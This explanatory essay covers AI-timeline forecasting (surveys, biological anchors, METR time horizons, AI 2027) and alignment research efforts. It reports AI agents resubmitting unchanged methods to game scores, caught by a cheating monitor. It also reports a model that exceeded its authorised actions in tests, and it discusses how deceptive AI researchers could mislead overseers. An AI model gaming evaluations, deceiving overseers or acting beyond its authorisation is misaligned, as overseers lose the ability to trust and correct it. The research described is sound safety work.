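In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. If each answer had a typical error of 30 years and the errors were unrelated, the average would typically be off by about nine months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average would typically be off by about 15 years, and adding a million respondents would barely reduce this error.

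Unlike the people at the fair, who could all see the ox, AI researchers have never seen a human-level machine. They also read the same papers and react to the same new products, so their errors are probably correlated. The surveys contain evidence of this, since the framing effects moved whole groups of randomly chosen respondents by decades, which could not happen if every error were individual. If the questions about tasks and occupations concern the same event, their 2023 medians cannot both be good estimates, because at least one must be more than 34 years away from whatever date the evidence best supports.

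Forecasters could correct for a shared error if they knew its direction. On recent benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro and the Mathematical Olympiad, experts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. But most of Michie's respondents, who were asked about human-level intelligence, predicted it too early. A reader in 2026 could use the first pattern to move the 2042 date earlier or the second to move it later.

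Grace offers a more modest defence of the surveys in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, saying there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but that governments cannot avoid guessing. A minister who decides to wait is betting that powerful AI is not close, and it is better to compare that bet with the forecasts of informed people than not to examine it. The surveys are also good evidence of what researchers believe, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. They show that experts do not agree that human-level AI is near, or that it is centuries away, since a quarter of them gave it more than a 60% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it less than 1%.

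## Forecasts from computing power and task length

A forecaster can find something that has been growing steadily and work out when it will be large enough, instead of asking people for a date. In Carie Mullins's 2012 retrospective study, the most thorough that Muehlhauser had seen, trend analysis usually beat expert judgement.

This comparison may make extrapolating trends look better than it is, because people can only extrapolate what somebody has measured, and technologies with long records of measurement may be easier to forecast by any method. For AI, Muehlhauser listed attempts to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power at a reasonable cost, and their dates ranged from about 2019 to 2087.

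Two later methods were more careful. Ajeya Cotra extrapolated the computation available for training AI, and the research organisation METR extrapolated the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Both tried to estimate dates without knowing how the final system would work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

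Since nobody knew the requirement, Cotra used several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, then in 32 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, it performs 10<sup>24</sup>. That is only ten times GPT-3's figure, and Cotra thought a machine would probably need far more. She gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible she found it:

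| Anchor | What it is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
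| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

Epoch AI explains that she reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

The horizon matters because a network needs a huge number of examples to learn from. If it has to act for an hour before anyone can tell whether it did well, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation as one that lasts a second.

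Each anchor was a probability distribution spread over several powers of ten, because the brain's computation and the number of examples are both very uncertain. Cotra then estimated what a developer could afford in each year *y*:

*C*(*y*) = spending on one training run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

The last factor counts better algorithms as if they were extra computers. If researchers find a way to train the same system with half the computation, *C* doubles. The probability that somebody can afford enough computation by year *y* is then

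Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · P(*R*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *C*(*y*)),

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the requirement according to anchor *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. For example, if an anchor has a weight of 30% and there is a 60% chance that its requirement is affordable by 2040, it adds 18 percentage points to the total for that year.

The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative inputs moved the median to 2090 and her aggressive ones moved it to 2040. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the report, she called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media.

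Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. Part of the change came from forecasting a different event with a lower bar, roughly AI that can automate AI research.

### A forecast of form inside a forecast of timing

Cotra made assumptions about the design of a transformative system, although her method did not require knowing it. The three horizon anchors, which received 65% of the weight, describe a large neural network that learns from examples, so she put most of her probability on deep learning. She also assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation needed for training. An invention that made computation much less important would not fit her model well.

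In a comment on Cotra's announcement, one admirer wrote that the framework assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks that data will be the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a higher requirement or a slower decline. This is true, but the dates then depend on what each user enters. A reader who replaced each number in her spreadsheet with his own best guess got a median of around 2030. A critic asked him why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that his intuition came first. The reader replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. That is a reasonable defence of using the model to think, but not of quoting its median.

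### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue. He argued that forecasting the date of AGI requires knowing three things: how much computing power there is, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about the third.

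Yudkowsky's main historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already faster than that in 2002. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec also expected human-level AI around 2010. It did not arrive, because matching the brain's speed was not enough with the algorithms of the time.

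Yudkowsky also thought the brain was a poor guide to what a machine needs. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps in sequence in that time, so a skilled designer should be able to get the same result with fewer operations. He expected AGI well before 2050, because if existing methods were going to take until then, researchers would have thirty years to find better ones.

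Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how people would develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explained that he used the method to set limits on when transformative AI would arrive. If training a very large network would eventually produce it, the date when that training becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, and a better idea could bring it sooner.

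If the report gives a latest date for transformative AI, as Karnofsky reads it, that answers Yudkowsky's point about efficiency, since better designs would only make the true date earlier. But people who quoted "50% by 2052" were treating 2052 as the median estimate, and on Karnofsky's reading they should have expected transformative AI somewhat earlier.

### What the inputs got wrong

Nobody can score Cotra's median forecast yet, because transformative AI in her sense has not arrived. Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing it with more recent forecasts, which could themselves be wrong. People can, however, compare Cotra's inputs with what happened from 2020 to 2025.

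Alexander relies on a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected computation, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the data centre boom. Most of the error was in algorithms, which she had expected to become 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, their efficiency tripled each year.

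Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2019 researchers could match that network's accuracy with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 70% a year. She reduced this to 30% because researchers could work directly on a benchmark like ImageNet but could not yet test improvements on a transformative system. Later research found that efficiency had improved much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 result had become easy.

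A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose adjusted computation was 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 and has grown at a constant rate since. The table gives the year in which it reaches three possible requirements:

| Annual growth | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's inputs) | 2033 | 2042 | 2051 |
| 4.7-fold (her source's 70% for algorithms) | 2030 | 2038 | 2045 |
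| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 2027 | 2032 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the first row suggests because she expected spending to grow more slowly once a single training run cost a noticeable share of national income. In the middle column, her inputs and Epoch AI's give dates ten years apart. The gap would have been about four years smaller if she had used her source's figure unchanged, and much of the rest came from the source itself.

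The table also shows why the strangest anchors distorted the forecast less than critics expected. A requirement 100,000 times higher delays the date by only nine years at Cotra's growth rate, and by five at the observed rate. Alexander finds that removing all but the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result. An error in the growth rate, however, builds up every year.

Tom Davidson, whose semi-informative priors ignored what AI systems could do, published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's. His corrections will have made the method impressively accurate if the true date turns out to be near 2030, but so far they show only that fixing the known errors brings the model into line with what many forecasters now believe. The threefold figure is uncertain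 because companies with the best algorithms may also have the most computers, which makes the contributions of algorithms and computers hard to separate.

Alexander also cites a criticism by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who pointed out that Cotra had entered single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Ranges would have widened the final distribution. Her forecast was most clearly premature in this respect, because she said openly that she had little evidence about one of the growth rates, but the result did not reflect that uncertainty.

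### Does averaging help?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. Multiplying several rough guesses can give a decent answer when each is off by about a factor of two, because some errors cancel out. With five such guesses, the typical total error is less than a factor of five. But this fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the truth. The post's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Nematodes clearly have no bearing on how hard it is to build a mind, so including them suggests that the process that produced all the anchors was flawed.

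This overstates the problem, since the evolution anchor had a weight of only 10% and served mainly as a very high estimate. The important errors were in growth rates, which are measurable, and they did not cancel out because most were in the same direction.

The post's second argument is that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count, though neither side had said in advance how large it would have to be. Yudkowsky's forecast that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median may well prove right, but so far progress has come mostly from the research tradition to which Cotra had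 given most of the weight in her forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method is based on what AI systems can do, so it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

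P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>).

The fit finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the system's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The value of *b* determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 60 minutes and *b* at 0.86, a system would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

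A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The system's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average across those tasks, not its chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

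METR found that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the horizons, plotted by release date, far better than a straight line did.

### Testing the trend on new systems

A trend fitted to old data deserves more trust if it predicts new data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 just before METR published the trend, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The published doubling time was 207 days, so the horizon expected 346 days later was

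60 minutes × 2<sup>346/207</sup> ≈ 3.2 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. On the published trend, systems would not have reached that horizon until March 2027. Between the two models, the horizon actually doubled about every 97 days.

Comparing one pair of models is a rough test, and the measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following sparse data too closely, and this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Reducing the bottom of the original interval by 20% gives 4.8 hours, which is still well above 3.2 hours.

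*METR Time Horizons* (2026) recalls that the original paper had already mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. Those rates would have predicted between 4.8 and 13.8 hours for February 2026, a range that includes the result. However, the faster rate was based on only six models, and METR's headline estimate was one doubling every seven months. A forecast that gave serious weight to both rates would have been wide but accurate.

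Doubling times fitted since then are much shorter when the fit starts in a later year. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Poleg's *Old/New* gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results up to April 2026. This pattern would be expected if growth were accelerating, but fits that use only the latest models have fewer measurements and more noise.

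### Running out of long tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter tasks and longer ones that the system often fails, but few of its tasks take a person several days. If a system completes nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours.

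METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to the chart in early September. METR had published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they were not robust. So no reliable measurement shows whether the trend continued through the summer of 2026, when the models that might have tested it came out.

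### The dates in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combined trends like METR's with a story about what would follow. In the scenario, AI becomes better at programming than the best humans in March 2027. AI systems then take over AI research, and by the end of that year there are machines far more capable than people.

The scenario's dates did not quite match its authors' forecasts. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though most of the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. The single most likely year can come well before the median because the probability of a later date is spread over several decades. Lifland's own median for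 AGI was 2031 at the time, partly because he allowed for the possibility that the team's model was wrong. He moved it to 2033 that July, after the team corrected the model.

Some of the model's early dates came from assuming that doublings would get shorter. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon would become infinite in 40 months. Something close to this may be possible, because a system that can notice and repair its own mistakes might handle a task of almost any length. But a few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish such a curve from an ordinary exponential, and the two give very different dates.

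In early 2026, the authors graded their 2025 predictions. They judged most of the qualitative ones to be roughly on schedule and estimated that progress on the quantitative ones was at 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario, coding agents scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best published score at the end of the year was about 81%. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028, 35 months after publication instead of 23.

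AI progress in 2025 was therefore slower than *AI 2027* predicted but more than twice as fast as METR's published trend, so it would be misleading to say simply that AI was behind or ahead of the forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has kept revising its model. In August 2026 it reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. It now forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so valuable for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses METR's horizons to help estimate how much computation this will take.

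### How long a horizon is long enough?

Chess ratings gave a fairly good date for when a program would beat the world champion, because the champion was rated on the same scale as the programs. METR's scale has no such figure for AGI. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, but adds that the equivalent on METR's graph might be quite different.

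Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, these are the dates at which the horizon would reach a working month or a working year:

| Doubling time | 167 hours (one month) | 2,000 hours (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

All six dates fall within about three years of each other, a much narrower range than in the surveys. However, they are dates for AI to succeed at half of the tasks of a particular kind in software. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with a result that a computer can score. The human times are for people who, like new employees, know little about the project. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score, and METR found that AI agents did much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of running automatic tests.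 It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests why the gap may be large. When software is easy to check, companies can train a model directly on writing it, and the model can test its own work and keep trying. According to the post, AI does far better on these tasks than on tasks it cannot check itself. Measured horizons could therefore grow quickly while AI makes much less progress on tasks such as deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

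A missing ability could also show up in the trend. A system that cannot learn from months of experience may fail at year-long projects, and its horizon would then stop growing somewhere below 2,000 hours. But METR's past data could not show this in advance, because the early part of a curve that later levels off looks almost the same as an exponential. The steady growth up to 12 hours is therefore weak evidence about what happens at 1,000 hours.

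The trend is more useful for short-range forecasts and as a signal to reconsider plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should choose such signals in advance, and one of their examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If growth continues at any of the three rates in the table, systems will pass that point on tasks like METR's by the spring of 2028. To detect this, someone would first have to build a test with enough tasks of that length.

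## The alignment of advanced AI

The alignment problem is how to make a capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. METR's tests measure whether a system can complete a task, but not whether it will do what its developers want when nobody is checking. Today's language models already have alignment failures, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. The problem is harder for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, because people may not be able to supervise it. Researchers have set a date for solving this harder version and spent years on particular methods, but they haven't agreed on what would count as a solution.

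### What would count as a solution?

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence. A footnote said that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. Alignment researchers have no agreed standard for judging this, as mathematicians do for proofs. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he would want more confidence than experiments alone could give. He hoped for some kind of formal verification, but thought nobody knew what it would look like.

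Alignment therefore only partly meets the first of the four conditions of understanding, having a defined goal. It does little better on measurement, because nobody can safely test a dangerous system by giving it a real chance to do harm. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. In 2023 Leike worried more that nobody would know how aligned systems were than that they would be misaligned.

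Researchers have listed missing parts, but two of their lists have almost nothing in common. In 2015 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, named five open problems, including how a system should reason about uncertain mathematical statements and about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner. Leike's list in 2023 included helping people judge work they cannot fully check, understanding how neural networks generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, and finding out what happens inside the networks. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no method that needed only resources to work, and that new breakthroughs were necessary.

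### Four years for superintelligence

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to first build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a person, and make sure it was trustworthy. Many copies would then work out how to align a slightly better successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

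Leike worked backwards from the deadline. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would work, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, provided that AI was capable enough by then. GPT-4, the best model when he made this plan, was not clever enough to help much.

Leike said the team chose four years because it was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly. The need for speed is a reason to want a solution by 2027, but it isn't evidence that one will exist. Leike was 85% confident that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. He gave no date for his estimate. Filan mentioned a play-money market that gave the plan a 15% chance, and Leike pointed out that this was for success within four years. The two figures are compatible,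 but someone who accepted both would think that, if the plan worked, there was a more than 80% chance it would take longer than four years.

Leike's reasons for optimism were also more about whether the plan would work than when it would. Language models had learned a lot about what people value. Training with human feedback had worked better than he expected, and researchers could measure their progress. Aligning a human-level researcher was a more modest goal than aligning superintelligence directly, and checking research is easier than doing it.

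The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed people who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more, and one said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years. OpenAI did not comment for the article. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, thanked him and described an approach that Kahn read as putting more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

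The target is therefore a poor test of whether researchers can forecast progress on alignment. The team had less than a quarter of the time it had planned for and, if Kahn's sources are right, far less computing power than the plan assumed. Leike had allowed for AI progressing faster or slower than expected, but not for his employer withdrawing its support. An outsider forecasting success by 2027 should have allowed for both the pace of AI progress and the possible loss of support.

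The four years end in July 2027, so someone could still meet the target. OpenAI's more recent dates are for automating AI research in general. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that its systems could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is about 20 months after Leike's date for an automated alignment researcher, and eight months after his team was due to have solved the whole alignment problem.

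### MIRI's bet on mathematics

MIRI had taken a very different approach. In a 2015 essay, it argued that researchers could find mathematical problems whose solutions would help make AI safe regardless of its design. It looked for these problems by asking what people would still be unable to do even if the task were much easier.

Its main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Programmers know how to build a system that, with unlimited computing power, would earn high scores from a sealed box. The system treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how the box works, discards those that contradict what it has seen, and takes the actions that the rest predict will score best. But if the system can open the box, the best action may be to break in and set the score to its maximum. A diamond-making system also needs a different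 kind of world model, in which it can identify carbon atoms and count how many are in diamond. It must still identify them after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program even for the Jupiter-sized computer, and MIRI concluded that some basic concepts were missing.

MIRI admitted that people are bad at predicting long-term technological trends, but thought they had a fairly good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were electronic computers. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could in principle play perfect chess, and Deep Blue later used the same basic idea. Like the stories about flight and fission, these examples are selected successes, and they leave out any theories about future machines that went unused.

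The history of neural networks also shows that engineers can build powerful systems long before anyone can explain why they work. MIRI accepted this and expected engineers to get far by trial and error, but thought they would need to be confident that a superintelligence was safe before testing it in the world. According to Soares in a MIRI question-and-answer session (2016), he and Paul Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align a system without a correct theory of how it performs abstract reasoning.

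In 2015 Soares said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of his five problems within five years. By October 2016 he counted serious progress on two or three of them, thanks to his colleague Scott Garrabrant's work on "logical induction", a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act as prices for bets that pay one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Garrabrant and his colleagues found an algorithm that sets these prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

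By Soares's own grading, progress exceeded his hopes. Scott Aaronson thought the result important, but reviewers for Open Philanthropy had found the preliminary work unimpressive. Progress on a problem also does not show that it was the right one to work on.

MIRI changed its strategy in January 2024, putting policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. This does not refute its claim that superintelligence needs better foundations, and its leaders still believe that building such a system without understanding it would be disastrous. But the 2015 essay went too far in saying that the foundations would be useful however long AGI took to arrive, because a theory is of little use if it comes after the systems it is meant to make safe.

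### Human feedback and interpretability

The main rival bet was that researchers could align neural networks by improving how they train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, it predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

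1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions match people's choices, and then train the language model to give answers that score well.

Leike had helped develop this method on video games, and at first he thought it might well not work. It later worked so well on language models that people preferred a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to a model 100 times its size without that training. The method had carried over to a kind of system that its developers had not designed it for. MIRI had wanted its mathematics to carry over in the same way, but there is little sign that developers use it to align today's models.

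Leike acknowledged an obvious limit of human feedback. The reward model learns what people think is a good answer, so training rewards a convincing mistake as much as a correct answer. He and OpenAI expected the method to fail for systems that people cannot supervise. They were therefore forecasting that the solution would come from the same research tradition but would need different methods.

One candidate is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. If one model writes a program and a second model points out a bug, a person who would have missed the bug can often confirm it. To measure whether a model reports the flaws it can detect, researchers plant flaws in good answers, train one copy of the model to pick out the flawed version, and ask another copy to criticise that version. If the first copy is right 95% of the time but the second mentions the flaw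 in only 60% of cases, the model can recognise many flaws that it does not report.

Filan objected that the training might produce criticism that only sounds right, which people would then use to train systems even better at sounding right. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern. He proposed measuring it by training models to be deceptive, with harmless goals, and checking whether the oversight caught them.

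Other researchers pursue interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. They can read and change every value inside an artificial network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, and in 2023 Leike knew of no decisive result on language models. He thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment, though it might detect a lie that a system's behaviour did not reveal. OpenAI's team worked on both approaches, partly so that it could use one to check the results of the other.

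### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Work on Leike's third bet, automated alignment research, continued after his team ended. He moved to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues there, including Leike, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

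Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a broader set of problems that August. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- deception
- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief)
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- following instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- making claims that a source does not support
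- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The rules forbade using benchmark data or copying good behaviour from a stronger model. Agents could read and build on each other's results.

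On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the method closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

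The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also usually did well in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour in a model. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

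Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The researchers each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then implemented their ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Another 30 runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

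The comparison was unequal, by the study's own account, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the best automated method was the one that scored highest of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the highest score would have been above average by luck. For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the figure for people is the average of six untested proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

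The agents also depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. The experiment with human starting points shows that the agents did not need a researcher to choose among known ideas, but it does not show that they could have succeeded without those ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best resulting model scored 65% on Petri, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agents had been optimising for Petri in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

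### What good scores leave open

The researchers chose these ten failures because they could measure them. The agents had a defined goal and quick feedback, as chess programmers had with ratings. Leike's forecast that language models would be suited to alignment research has therefore held up well for such problems. The hardest part of aligning superintelligence may be finding the right thing to measure.

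*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems that do research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to sabotage anything. This could happen because people make systematic mistakes when they judge what a set of experiments implies about a more capable system. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people do not notice. Leike had relied on research being easier to check than to do, which can be true on average but false for the errors that matter most.

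Bowkis and colleagues also warn about adding up evidence. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals or that it is not. They read ten papers, each of which makes the innocent explanation twice as likely relative to the other. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the system is dangerous. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how such systems behave, which the reader still thinks has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers would then show nothing. The chance of danger is then

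0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times higher. Automated researchers could make this problem worse, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots.

The August study found a mild version of the problem with honest reporting. Its monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. But the agents often wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic accepts that future models may not.

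A month later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a far more capable model, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix this in time, so recognising an alignment failure is evidently not always enough to remove it from a leading model. The August study is consistent with this, since its main experiments used small models and short training runs. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a system works for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

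The decision also shows that tests can stop a release. In 2023 Leike called this the easy case, because nobody would deploy a system that everyone agrees is misaligned. He was more afraid of a case where the system is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried and each week of delay costs a billion dollars.

### Planning for several levels of difficulty

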